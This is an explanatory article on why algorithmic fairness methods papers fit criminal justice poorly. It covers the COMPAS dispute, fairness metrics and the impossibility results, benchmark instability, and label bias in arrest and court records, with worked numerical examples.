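# Why algorithmic fairness methods papers often fit criminal justice poorly

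## Risk scores in American courts and the dispute over COMPAS

Algorithmic fairness is a field of machine learning that studies whether predictive models treat groups of people differently, and how to change the models that do. Its researchers publish new measures of unfairness and new algorithms to reduce it, and they usually demonstrate the algorithms on real data. Very often they use records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, each with a score from a commercial program called COMPAS that estimates the person's chance of committing another crime. The news organisation ProPublica published these records in 2016 with an investigation that accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that algorithmic fairness research of this kind fits criminal justice poorly, for four connected reasons. To follow the argument, a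 reader needs some idea of how a criminal case runs, what a risk score is, and what the two sides disagreed about in 2016.

### From arrest to trial

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, describes the arrest of an 18-year-old woman in a Fort Lauderdale suburb in spring 2014. She and a friend had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, tried to ride them, and dropped them when a woman came running, but a neighbour had already called the police. She was charged with burglary and petty theft over goods worth $80, and a computer program scored her risk of future crime at 8 out of 10.

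Most defendants in Broward County answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they are booked into jail after arrest, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The software uses their answers to produce at least three scores before trial, which rate the risk of any new offence, of violence, and of failing to appear in court.

The next steps vary because each state runs its own system, but *The Justice System*, from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, describes the usual order. The prosecutor decides whether to file charges, and if there are none the accused must go free. Otherwise the accused comes before a judge or magistrate, who explains the charges and decides whether there is probable cause to hold the person. The judge often decides on bail at the same hearing. The options include release on a promise to return, release to a third party's custody, a money bond,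 and conditions such as drug tests. Bail was traditionally meant to bring the accused back for trial, but many jurisdictions now also let judges detain people charged with serious offences whom they consider dangerous.

Broward County mainly uses COMPAS for decisions about pretrial release, before any court has convicted the defendant of the charge. Defendants who are not released wait for trial in jail instead of at home. In many places, the case then goes through a preliminary hearing or a grand jury before the defendant enters a plea. If the judge accepts a guilty plea, there is no trial. If the defendant pleads not guilty, a jury or a judge hears the evidence, and a conviction leads to a sentence, which may include prison and later parole.

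Scores can also be used at those later stages. In 2016 Angwin and colleagues listed nine states where judges received them at sentencing, and the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape* also covers their use in jails, prisons, parole and probation.

### What a risk assessment instrument is

A risk assessment instrument turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of some outcome, such as a new arrest, a new conviction or a missed court date. Developers usually choose factors that correlate with the outcome, such as age, criminal record or employment history, give each factor points according to the strength of the correlation, and add up the points. The total corresponds to an estimated likelihood. Companies, non-profits and academics have built hundreds of these instruments.

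Risk scores are much older than the machine learning papers. Some jurisdictions, including Manhattan, have used them for more than 50 years, according to The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration*. Psychologists and criminologists have studied them for decades, mostly hoping to improve on unaided human judgement, and have developed their own standards for testing them.

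Despite decades of study, not every tool had been well tested. In 2013 the psychologist Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 instruments used in the United States and found that, for most of them, only one or two American studies had tested the predictions, often by the people who had developed the tool. Desmarais, later one of Bao's co-authors, told ProPublica that she could find no substantial set of American studies on racial bias.

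The few existing studies had already reached different conclusions. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp examined 34,000 federal offenders, found higher average scores for Black people, and concluded that bias in the instrument did not explain the gap. Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army had instead counted wrong classifications among 532 men in a work-release programme. He found that a different instrument had wrongly classified 42.7% of the African Americans as high-risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men. ProPublica adopted Whiteacre's method.

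COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now Equivant), is a fairly minor tool at the bail stage. Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *National Tools*, a count by campaign groups, lists it in at least 11 counties, home to 4.3 million people. The same count lists the Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, in five states and 59 further counties, home to 56.3 million. California Courts' *Pretrial Release* page covers validation studies of four pretrial tools, none of them COMPAS. So even a sound finding about COMPAS in Broward County would need a separate argument before it applied to the tools most American defendants encounter.

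### What ProPublica found and what Northpointe answered

ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the Broward sheriff's office had on file for 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 people who were scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. It counted a person as a recidivist if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for failing to appear in court.

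COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica merged medium and high into a single "higher risk" class in its analysis of 7,214 people with a full two years of records. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

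In a 37-page reply, Northpointe accused ProPublica of ignoring the base rate, the share of each group with a new arrest, which was 51% for Black defendants in the data and 39% for white defendants. Northpointe also argued that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's own tables support this, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with that rating had a new arrest.

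ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* rejected the charge about base rates. Its analysis had included a regression that held prior crimes, later re-arrest, age and sex constant, and Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. The match with the 45% above is a coincidence. Barenstein later found, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), that a processing error had made the re-arrest rates in the file too high. But correcting the file would not have ended the dispute, because the two sides were calculating different things.

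### Why both sides could be right

Say that a tool "flags" a person when it puts them in the higher-risk class. In this vocabulary a "positive" is a prediction of re-arrest, so the word carries no approval. The measures differ in whom they count:

- The *false positive rate* is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool flagged.
- The *true positive rate* is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool flagged. The remainder make up the false negative rate.
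- *Precision* is the share of flagged people who went on to have a new arrest.

ProPublica grouped people by whether they were later re-arrested and compared how COMPAS had rated them, while Northpointe grouped people by rating and compared how often they were re-arrested. ProPublica's comparison corresponds to *equalised odds*, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defined. It requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate each to be equal across groups. Northpointe's comparison corresponds to *calibration*, which in machine learning means that people with the same score have the same re-arrest rate in every group. (Psychologists use the word for agreement between predicted and observed risk.) COMPAS violates equalised odds and comes close to satisfying calibration.

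A third criterion, *demographic parity*, requires only that the tool flag the same share of each group. The difference between those shares is the *demographic parity gap*. The criterion is popular in fairness research but fits criminal risk scores poorly. Hardt and colleagues object that it rules out even a perfect predictor when outcome rates differ between groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds it difficult to justify for predictions of re-arrest and does not pursue it.

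An example with two groups of 1,000 people illustrates the conflict. The groups differ only in their base rate of new arrests. In both, the tool flags 60% of the people who will have a new arrest, and 60% of the people it flags do have one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| People without a new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, flagged | 200 | 120 |
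| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A defender of the tool can correctly point out that its flags are right six times in ten in each group. A critic can answer, also correctly, that people in group A who stay out of trouble are more than twice as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B.

The reason is arithmetic. If 60% of flags are right, then every 300 correct flags come with 200 wrong ones. Group A has more people with a new arrest, so it has more correct flags and therefore more wrong ones, and those wrong flags fall on a smaller pool of people without a new arrest. Chouldechova puts this into one equation, where p is the base rate:

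false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

This gives 40% for group A (1 × 2/3 × 0.6) and 17% for group B (3/7 × 2/3 × 0.6). If p differs between groups, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too, except in degenerate cases such as a tool that never makes a false flag. Moving the cut-off does not remove the conflict. Chouldechova tested COMPAS with a threshold of 7 instead of 4 and still found a large imbalance in the error rates.

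The table understates the disparity between the groups, because its tool has equal precision in both but is not calibrated. Among people without a flag, 40% of group A and 17% of group B go on to have a new arrest. Suppose the tool were calibrated, so that 60% of flagged people and 20% of unflagged people in both groups had a new arrest. To match the base rates, it would have to flag 750 people in group A and 250 in group B. The false positive rates would then be 60% and 14%, and the true positive rates 90% and 50%, so both kinds of error would differ between the groups, in the same directions as in Broward County.

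Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that risk scores expressed as probabilities generally cannot meet three fairness conditions at once. The first is that, within each group, a score should match the actual re-arrest rate, so that 60% of people who score 0.6 are re-arrested. The second is that the average score of people who are re-arrested should be the same in both groups, and the third is that the same should hold for people who are not. All three can hold only if the groups have equal re-arrest rates or the prediction is perfect, and they can nearly hold only if one of those cases is nearly true. Kleinberg and his coauthors read ProPublica's critique as concerning the second and third conditions, and the defenders of COMPAS as having established the first. The theorem applies to human judges' risk estimates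 as well as to software because it does not depend on how the scores are produced.

The impossibility result doesn't settle whether a risk score should have equal error rates across groups or equal chances of re-arrest at each score. Equalising the error rates would mean that people in different groups with the same score had different chances of re-arrest, which gives a judge a reason to read the score differently depending on race. Chouldechova shows how to calculate the effect of leaving the error rates unequal. If a high rating adds a fixed penalty, the average gap between the groups, among people with no new arrest, equals that penalty times the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, a rating that added 30 days in jail would keep Black defendants with no new arrest there about six days longer, on average, than white ones. This calculation assumes that a high rating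 hurts, but some agencies use scores to decide who gets help, and there a mistaken flag may be a benefit. Choosing between the metrics therefore requires knowing how a court or agency uses the score, which ProPublica's file doesn't record.

### The argument of *It's COMPASlicated*

The dispute gave computer scientists a clean mathematical problem and a public dataset containing race, criminal history and an outcome. In 2019 Barenstein described the dataset as perhaps the most widely used in algorithmic fairness.

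Bao and colleagues direct their criticism at methods papers that use the ProPublica file. These papers offer a new measure or algorithm and use data to show that it works. A substantive paper uses fairly standard methods to find out something about the world, including a dataset's own faults. Barenstein's check of the ProPublica file is substantive by that definition, so the criticism does not apply to it.

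The first of their four reasons is the focus on methods. The author of a methods paper has to show that an algorithm outperforms others, and so reduces an aim such as greater equity in risk assessment to a number for comparing algorithms. A paper can do this well without being relevant to any court.

That focus leads to the second reason, decontextualisation, which means using data without knowing how officials produced them or what decisions they use them to make. Researchers who use the file only to compare methods have little reason to ask how an arrest came to be recorded in it.

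The third reason is the way the field publishes. Machine learning papers mostly go to conferences with short review cycles, and authors sometimes add an experiment on a new dataset during the rebuttal period, when they have as little as a few days to answer reviewers. They can use a free file with demographic labels in that time, but not court records that take months of applications to obtain.

The fourth reason makes the other three worse. Once an influential paper has used a dataset, later authors repeat the experiment so that reviewers can compare results. A flawed experiment then becomes a benchmark, the standard test for scoring competing methods.

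"It's COMPASlicated" appeared at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Its eight authors include computer scientists, psychologists who study risk assessment, and a researcher at the American Civil Liberties Union. The paper asks researchers to stop using criminal justice data as a generic example and to learn the setting before drawing conclusions about it. It does not ask them to give up the data or quantitative methods.

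Their argument is better supported in some parts than in others. They cite a good deal of empirical work by others on the faults in the data. Their claims about the habits of methods papers rest mostly on reasoning, individual examples, and what one of them had noticed several times while reviewing conference submissions. They did not sample papers to count how many made the mistakes they describe, and they did not trace any court's decision back to a fairness algorithm.

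At least one paper openly confirms Bao and colleagues' account of the pressure to compare results with earlier work. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) proposes a way to trade off the fairness criteria that Kleinberg and colleagues proved incompatible. It acknowledges the objections of Bao and colleagues but still reports results on COMPAS, explaining that it improves on a method first presented on that dataset, so readers need the comparison.

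## What a fairness methods paper sets out to show

The methods papers that Bao and colleagues criticise usually contain the same kind of experiment. A researcher takes a table of records about people, trains several models to predict one column from the others, and compares how often each model is right and how differently it treats two groups. The paper succeeds if the new algorithm does better than the older ones.

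### The standard experiment

Each record has three parts. X stands for the features, such as age and number of prior arrests. A is the protected attribute, such as race. Y is the label, which in the ProPublica file is 1 if the person had a new arrest within two years and 0 if not.

Methods papers generally assume that every record is a random draw from a stable population, in which features X, group A and outcome Y always follow the same joint distribution. This assumption allows the researcher to split the file at random, train on one part, and treat the results on the other part as an estimate for people the model has never seen. The split cannot test the assumption. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) points out that test records chosen at random share the biases of the training records, so the reported fairness can be wrong if those biases came from circumstances that will not recur.

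The researcher then looks for the most accurate model that keeps the difference between groups below some limit. With demographic parity as the fairness metric, the problem is:

minimise P(h(X) ≠ Y) over all h in H

subject to |P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1)| ≤ ε

H is the family of models being considered, such as all logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and turn the total into a probability. The letter h is one model in that family, and h(X) is its prediction for a person, with 1 meaning a flag. P is a probability in the assumed population, so the first line is the share of people for whom the prediction is wrong. The second line is the demographic parity gap, and ε (epsilon) is the largest gap the researcher will tolerate. An ε of 0.05 lets the groups' flagged shares differ by up to five percentage points, and an ε of 0 requires them to be equal. For equalised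 odds, the researcher replaces the second line with two limits, one for people with a new arrest and one for people without.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers substitute averages over the training records. The problem is still hard to solve because training algorithms need quantities that change smoothly, and a small change in a model's weights either flips a prediction or leaves it the same. Many methods papers propose ways around this difficulty. Some alter the records before training, and others adjust a finished model's output, for instance by giving each group its own cut-off. The most common approach changes the training itself. *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (2020) lists three ways to do this: adding a penalty for unfairness, imposing a constraint like the one above, or training the model against an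 adversary, which is a second model trained to predict people's group from the first model's predictions.

The penalty version replaces the limit ε with a weight λ (lambda), and maximises accuracy minus λ times the gap. A larger λ favours a smaller gap, usually with some loss of accuracy. The researcher solves the problem for many values of ε or λ and plots each model's accuracy against its gap. One method beats another if its models are more accurate at the same gap. The 2020 paper criticised earlier comparisons for looking at single points and ignoring how the results change along this curve.

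### A case from October 2026

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) addresses a later stage, when an organisation already has several classifiers and wants to find the best one while cases arrive one at a time. Its example is a hospital with three models for predicting readmission. The method tries the classifiers on incoming cases, tracks the results, and moves towards whichever has the highest accuracy minus λ times the gap.

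To test such a method, they need sets of classifiers that differ in accuracy and fairness, and one set comes from the ProPublica file. They kept 5,278 Black and white defendants, trained 18 classifiers on 3,166 of them, and held back the other 2,112, of whom 47.1% had a new arrest. The classifiers do not use the COMPAS score, only seven facts: age, sex, number of prior offences, three counts of juvenile offences, and whether the current charge is a felony or a misdemeanour.

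The table lists six of the 18. The number of correct predictions and the last row follow from the published figures by arithmetic.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Correct, of 2,112 | Demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67.05% | 1,416 | 26.20 |
| Decision tree, three levels deep | 67.00% | 1,415 | 23.92 |
| Random forest (200 decision trees that vote) | 66.34% | 1,401 | 22.92 |
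| Logistic regression, mild fairness penalty | 66.00% | 1,394 | 19.15 |
| Logistic regression, heavy fairness penalty | 57.53% | 1,215 | 6.39 |
| Boosted trees, cut-off set for a small gap | 55.87% | 1,180 | 3.06 |
| Flag nobody | 52.9% | 1,117 | 0 |

Logistic regression correctly classifies 15 more people than the random forest, but its gap is 3.28 points wider. The random forest is the better of the two if λ exceeds about 0.22, meaning the user would give up more than 0.22 points of accuracy to narrow the gap by one point. This choice matters less once the small decision tree is included, because it correctly classifies only one fewer person than logistic regression and its gap is 2.28 points narrower.

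The formula also gives odd results at larger weights. At λ = 1, a point of gap counts as much as a point of accuracy, and flagging nobody scores 52.9, slightly higher than all 18 classifiers. Kher and colleagues call λ a policy preference and test 44 values of it on this file, which is reasonable for a general method. A court using the formula would have to choose one value and justify it.

This experiment shows a method designer whether the selection method finds the best classifier for each value of λ. Across the seven datasets in the main text, the method's loss was the lowest, or within 0.1 points of the lowest, in all 14 comparisons at the two extremes, where only accuracy or only fairness counts. Each result is an average over 10,000 runs of 50,000 cases, so a run on the ProPublica file draws each of the 2,112 people about 24 times.

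The repeated runs make the evaluation of the selection method precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty in the 15-person difference between the two classifiers, because every run reuses the same trained models and the same defendants. If logistic regression and the random forest disagreed about one person in ten, or 211 people, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 15.

A court would still lack some basic information. Accuracy counts a wrongly flagged person and a missed re-arrest equally, so the 15 people could be mostly wrongly flagged or mostly missed re-arrests. A narrower gap could come from flagging fewer Black defendants or from flagging more white ones. The experiment does not specify what happens to a flagged person. Because the classifiers don't use the COMPAS score, the comparison doesn't show whether any of them would improve on the tool Broward County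 already has.

### Methods papers and substantive papers

Bao and colleagues argue that this mismatch is inherent to methods papers. Such a paper only has to show that its method outperforms others, so they describe its data as passive, meaning that the researcher uses the records to rank algorithms without learning anything new about arrests or courts. Reviewers examine the algorithm and the ranking far more closely than any remark about criminal justice, and prominent conferences can spread a mistaken remark widely.

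A substantive paper studies the data themselves. For example, a methods paper uses the column for race as A, but Kristian Lum, one of Bao's co-authors, and her colleagues examined how consistently police officers recorded people's race. They found inconsistencies for every group except people recorded as Black. The study used simple statistics and didn't show that one algorithm outperformed others. But its finding matters for any fairness metric that compares groups by that column, since the metric will be inaccurate if officers put people in the wrong group.

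The claim about unequal scrutiny is plausible, but it may overstate how carefully reviewers check the technical side. Several researchers have tested how well the usual comparisons hold up when the random split, the metric or the dataset changes, and the results suggest that reviewers let through many weak comparisons too.

### How stable the wins are

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, tested four fairness algorithms and several ordinary ones on five datasets, including two versions of the ProPublica file. They ran each algorithm on ten random splits, with two-thirds of the records for training and one-third for testing. No algorithm was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. A single algorithm's results also varied greatly between splits, which they believed nobody had reported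 before. Because one split was not enough, they advised authors to report performance over a moderate number of splits.

The problem persisted after this advice. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that build fairness into training, again warned that minor differences in how data is prepared and split could change performance significantly.

To see how this instability affects individual defendants, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 logistic regressions on different random resamples of the COMPAS training data and compared the predictions for two people. All 100 models predicted re-arrest for one person, but they split evenly on the other. The second person's prediction therefore depended on which resample the researcher drew.

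They measure this with *self-consistency*, the probability that two models from the same training process, each with its own resample, agree about a person. If B0 of B models predict no re-arrest and B1 predict re-arrest, the estimate is:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B0 × B1 / (B × (B − 1))

The value is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With 101 models, it falls below 0.7 once about 19 of them differ from the rest. Cooper and colleagues trained random forests on COMPAS and found that about half of the people in the test set scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored around 0.5. The models' average error rates differed little between groups, so a classifier can look fair on the usual metrics while its predictions for many people are close to a coin toss.

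They also make a stronger claim, that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the average gap in false positive rates was 2.1 points, and it stayed between 1.8 and 3 points when they combined many models and declined to predict where the models disagreed too much. The gap varied widely between individual models, so a researcher who trains one model, finds a large gap and removes it may have corrected a gap that arose by chance in that model.

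This second claim needs caution on the ProPublica data. Logistic regression has a demographic parity gap of 26 points in Kher's table. Given the re-arrest rates ProPublica reported for Black and white defendants, such a model could have nearly equal false positive rates only if its true positive rate were at least about 30 points higher for Black defendants, which would not be close to fair. This discrepancy may arise partly because Cooper and colleagues compare white defendants with everyone else. The finding about arbitrary predictions is better supported, because self-consistency does not depend on the labels or on how researchers group people.

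Even a stable improvement on one metric may come at the expense of another. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, proved an equation that shows how much. It applies to any score that is calibrated overall, meaning that 60% of all the people who score 0.6 have a new arrest, even if the rate differs by group:

miscalibration between groups + error imbalance between groups = mean squared error × difference in group share

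Miscalibration is the difference in re-arrest rates between people from different groups who have the same score. Error imbalance is the difference in scores between people from different groups who have the same outcome. Both are weighted averages that give the most weight where the two groups overlap. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, which is 0 or 1. The last term is one group's share of the people with a new arrest minus its share of the people without one. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

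In the example with groups A and B from the previous section, group A makes up 62.5% of the people with a new arrest (500 of 800) and 41.7% of the people without (500 of 1,200), a difference of 0.208. The tool's flags become a score that is calibrated overall if every flagged person gets 0.60 and every unflagged person gets 0.27, the actual re-arrest rates in the two classes. The score's mean squared error is 0.213, so the budget is 0.213 × 0.208, or 0.044. About 0.033 of the budget is miscalibration, because 40% of the unflagged people in group A have a new arrest, compared with 17% in group B. The other 0.011 comes from the unequal false positive rates.

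The calibrated version of the tool flags 750 people in group A and 250 in group B. Its mean squared error is 0.200, so the budget is 0.042. That budget now consists entirely of unequal error rates, with no miscalibration left. A paper would therefore show a complete success if it reported only calibration, and a large decline in fairness if it reported only error rates.

So a fairness method that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can only move unfairness from one of these forms to another, and one that increases the error also increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin ran methods from two popular software toolkits on the COMPAS data and found that reducing one metric tended to worsen another while the total grew. Such methods can still be useful, since a court might care much more about false positives than about calibration. The budget also excludes demographic parity, and it is a net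 sum in which a disparity against one group can cancel a disparity against the other. But a method that does better on one of these metrics still needs a reason, based on the setting, for preferring that metric.

Results may also fail to carry over to other datasets. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one existing method, which chooses separate cut-offs for each group after training, to eight evaluations in fields including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. Among the 14 combinations of model and dataset with a demographic parity gap above 20 points, the method narrowed the gap in nine. Among the four with a gap below five points, it widened the gap in three. (Two of the eight evaluations use the same law school records, and counting those once gives six of 11 or seven of 12 for the larger gaps.)

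Narla measured the gap between the most and least flagged of six racial groups. On the ProPublica file, the method at first increased this gap from 54.5 to 71.4 percentage points for logistic regression and from 56.8 to 71.4 for a random forest. The increase came from two very small groups, as the test set of 1,235 included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The flagged share of Native American defendants could only be 0% or 100%, and the share of Asian defendants could only change in steps of one-seventh. The 71.4-point gap is five-sevenths, and a different prediction for one Asian defendant could change it by 14 points. When groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded, the method reduced the gap from 38.5 to 18.7 points for logistic regression and from 20.2 to 16.3 for the random forest. The overall count rose from nine of 14 to 13 of 14.

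So better measurement can support a method as well as discredit it. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) objects to the practice behind such mistakes, computing one number on a test set and comparing it with a fixed limit. This produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of each group and identify cases with too few people to conclude anything.

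A narrower gap can also hide a change that most people would not call an improvement. In Narla's data on personal loans, a model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the adjustment, the ratio was almost exactly one, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4%. Some of this increase may have come from a different rule for choosing cut-offs, which Narla introduced at the same time. A court's risk score could likewise reach parity by flagging many more people of every race.

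### The defence of methods papers

It is legitimate for a methods paper to use the ProPublica file, since a general method has to be tried on some data. Kher and colleagues prove a limit on how much their selection method can lose while it is still learning, and the proof holds for any data that meet its assumptions. Their experiments check whether the method also works well at realistic sizes. The file suits this purpose because its data are real, it is small, the outcome is hard to predict, and the groups differ in their re-arrest rates. Elzayn and Goldin need even less from the file. Their equation is a theorem, and the COMPAS experiment confirms that estimates from a finite sample stay close to it. Both papers' results would mean the same if the records were about loans.

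Kher and colleagues' paper also fits this defence. They put the COMPAS results in an appendix, use an insurance company and a hospital as motivating examples, and make no claim about what a court should do. Their 18 classifiers are only candidates for the selection method, so asking which is best for defendants would misread the paper's purpose.

Technical work can matter to courts, too. Chouldechova and Kleinberg's mathematical results about incompatible fairness criteria explained why ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. Suresh Venkatasubramanian took part in both sides of this discussion, co-writing the 2018 comparison with Friedler and "It's COMPASlicated". The 2018 paper identified the difficulty of comparing methods properly as the main obstacle to using fairness algorithms in practice and offered a shared benchmark as a remedy.

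Bao and colleagues would reply that readers may mistake even a modest experiment on arrest records for a finding about criminal justice. They give no evidence of how often this happens, and readers of a paper like Kher's would have little excuse for it. But if any dataset would do, it is fair to ask why authors choose one that invites this confusion, other than to compare their results with earlier papers.

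The defence does not cover a paper that cites ProPublica's investigation as its motive and then presents a smaller gap on the same data as progress for defendants. That claim is about people in Broward County, so it depends on whether a new arrest is a good measure of a new crime and whether the data record arrests correctly.

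## What arrest and court records measure, and what they miss

Most methods papers treat the label Y as the truth about a person. *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures* (2020), which proposes a way to learn fair prediction rules, uses ProPublica's two-year re-arrest records "as ground truth". A false positive in these data is a person whom the tool flagged and who has no new arrest on record. Treating the records as the truth means describing that person as someone the tool wrongly predicted would commit a new crime. The two descriptions match only if police arrest everyone who commits a new crime and nobody who doesn't.

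### From a crime to a label

A crime became a label in ProPublica's file only if police learned of it, identified a suspect and booked that person into jail, and the case reached the Broward County court records. Police never learn of many crimes. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites survey estimates that police heard of only about two in five violent crimes in 2019.

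These losses distort fairness comparisons most when they differ between groups, a problem called label bias. Drug offences are the clearest case. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), a law article, cites figures in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of people who use illegal drugs. Police find most drug offences by looking for them, so arrests partly reflect where officers look.

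Researchers who test risk assessment instruments have therefore often preferred arrests for violent crime. Police have less discretion over these arrests, and the racial mix of the people arrested roughly matches the mix that victims describe in surveys. Fogliato and colleagues tested whether arrests for violent crime reliably measure violent offending. They used police reports of nearly 3.5 million incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

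| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

This gap is the reverse of the one for drugs, since white offenders were more likely to be caught. Much of it comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Police in each area arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and 5% of those with a white one.

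Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data are not enough to tell whether either explanation is right. The researchers' regression estimates of the effect of the offender's race changed in size, and sometimes in sign, with the mix of incidents, so they drew no causal conclusion. Some agencies may also fail to report incidents that end without an arrest, which would exaggerate the differences between places. Florida is not among the 16 states, so the study gives no direct estimate for Broward County.

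No single correction would repair the label. A tool trained on Tennessee's arrests would underestimate the risk of people who resemble Memphis offenders. It would also underestimate the risk of people who commit rape, because so few rapes lead to an arrest. Most tools also use counts of prior arrests or convictions as features, which have the same problem. Fogliato and colleagues note that these counts miss more of the crimes of frequent offenders, who are less likely to be caught for any one crime. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a law professor and former public defender in New Orleans. In her experience, she could infer little about a Black man there from three past arrests except that he lived in the city, but the same record suggested that a white man was really bad news.

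### A fair score on an unfair record

A small example shows how label bias affects the standard fairness metrics. Groups C and D each have 1,000 people, and 400 in each group commit a new crime. Police arrest half of those 400 in group C and a quarter in group D, roughly the rates for simple assault in Nashville and Memphis. They arrest no innocent people. One model predicts the arrest record perfectly, and another identifies everyone who actually reoffends.

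| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| People with a new arrest | 200 | 100 |
| **Model that matches the record** | | |
| People flagged | 200 | 100 |
| False positive rate against the record | 0% | 0% |
| Share of real reoffenders flagged | 50% | 25% |
| **Model that finds every reoffender** | | |
| People flagged | 400 | 400 |
| False positive rate against the record | 25% | 33% |
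| Precision against the record | 50% | 25% |

Measured against arrests, the model that matches the record satisfies equalised odds and is perfectly calibrated. But it flags twice as many people in group C as in group D, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. The model that flags every reoffender and nobody else makes no mistakes, but its false positive rates look unequal when measured against arrests. Among people without a new arrest, it flags 200 of 800 in group C (25%) and 300 of 900 in group D (33%), all of whom reoffended without being caught.

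A researcher who saw only the record would try to adjust the better model. To lower group D's false positive rate to 25%, a fairness method could remove the flags from 75 people who reoffended but were not arrested again. The adjusted model would satisfy equalised odds and flag 400 people in group C but only 325 in group D.

Accuracy is misleading too. Measured against the record, the model that finds every reoffender is correct for 75% of the 2,000 people, while a model that flags nobody is correct for 85%.

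Statisticians can test how much a result would change under different amounts of label bias, and Bao and colleagues list several papers that do this. One of them found that imposing fairness on labels with group-dependent errors can reduce both accuracy and fairness, as measured against the true labels. Choosing the right correction requires an estimate of the errors, but nobody has a complete list of crimes to compare with the arrests. Some criminologists also use self-reported offending, which captures more crime but has its own errors. *Beyond Incompatibility* concedes that the COMPAS data have no reliable ground truth.

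### Missed court dates

Many pretrial tools also predict failure to appear, meaning a missed court date for any reason. Courts are interested in it because they may detain people to prevent flight. Bao and colleagues cite Supreme Court decisions that treat flight and violent crime as two of the few concerns that justify pretrial detention.

Few researchers have data on flight, so they use missed court dates instead. In surveys, people say they missed court because of work, scheduling or transport, problems that are more common among poorer defendants and vary with race. A person who attends nine hearings and misses the tenth because a bus is late can get the same label as one who leaves the state. Jail is a drastic response to a transport problem when a text reminder may be enough.

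This problem affects ProPublica's file less than the data behind other tools, because ProPublica did not analyse the COMPAS score for failure to appear and did not count an arrest for missing a hearing as a new crime.

### Charges that never led to a conviction

Officials' decisions also shape the inputs of a risk score. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, studied the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco. The officer who brings an arrested person to jail chooses the booking charges, with virtually no oversight. The district attorney decides which charges to pursue about 48 hours later, but the tool's report is due within 24 hours, so the tool uses the booking charges.

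San Francisco's version of the tool first rated the risk of a missed court date and of a new arrest on six-point scales. A table turned the two ratings into one of four recommendations, from release without active supervision to "Release Not Recommended". A booking charge such as robbery or murder led directly to the strictest recommendation, whatever the ratings, and a charge such as arson raised the recommendation by one level. A separate warning flag for violence could also make it stricter.

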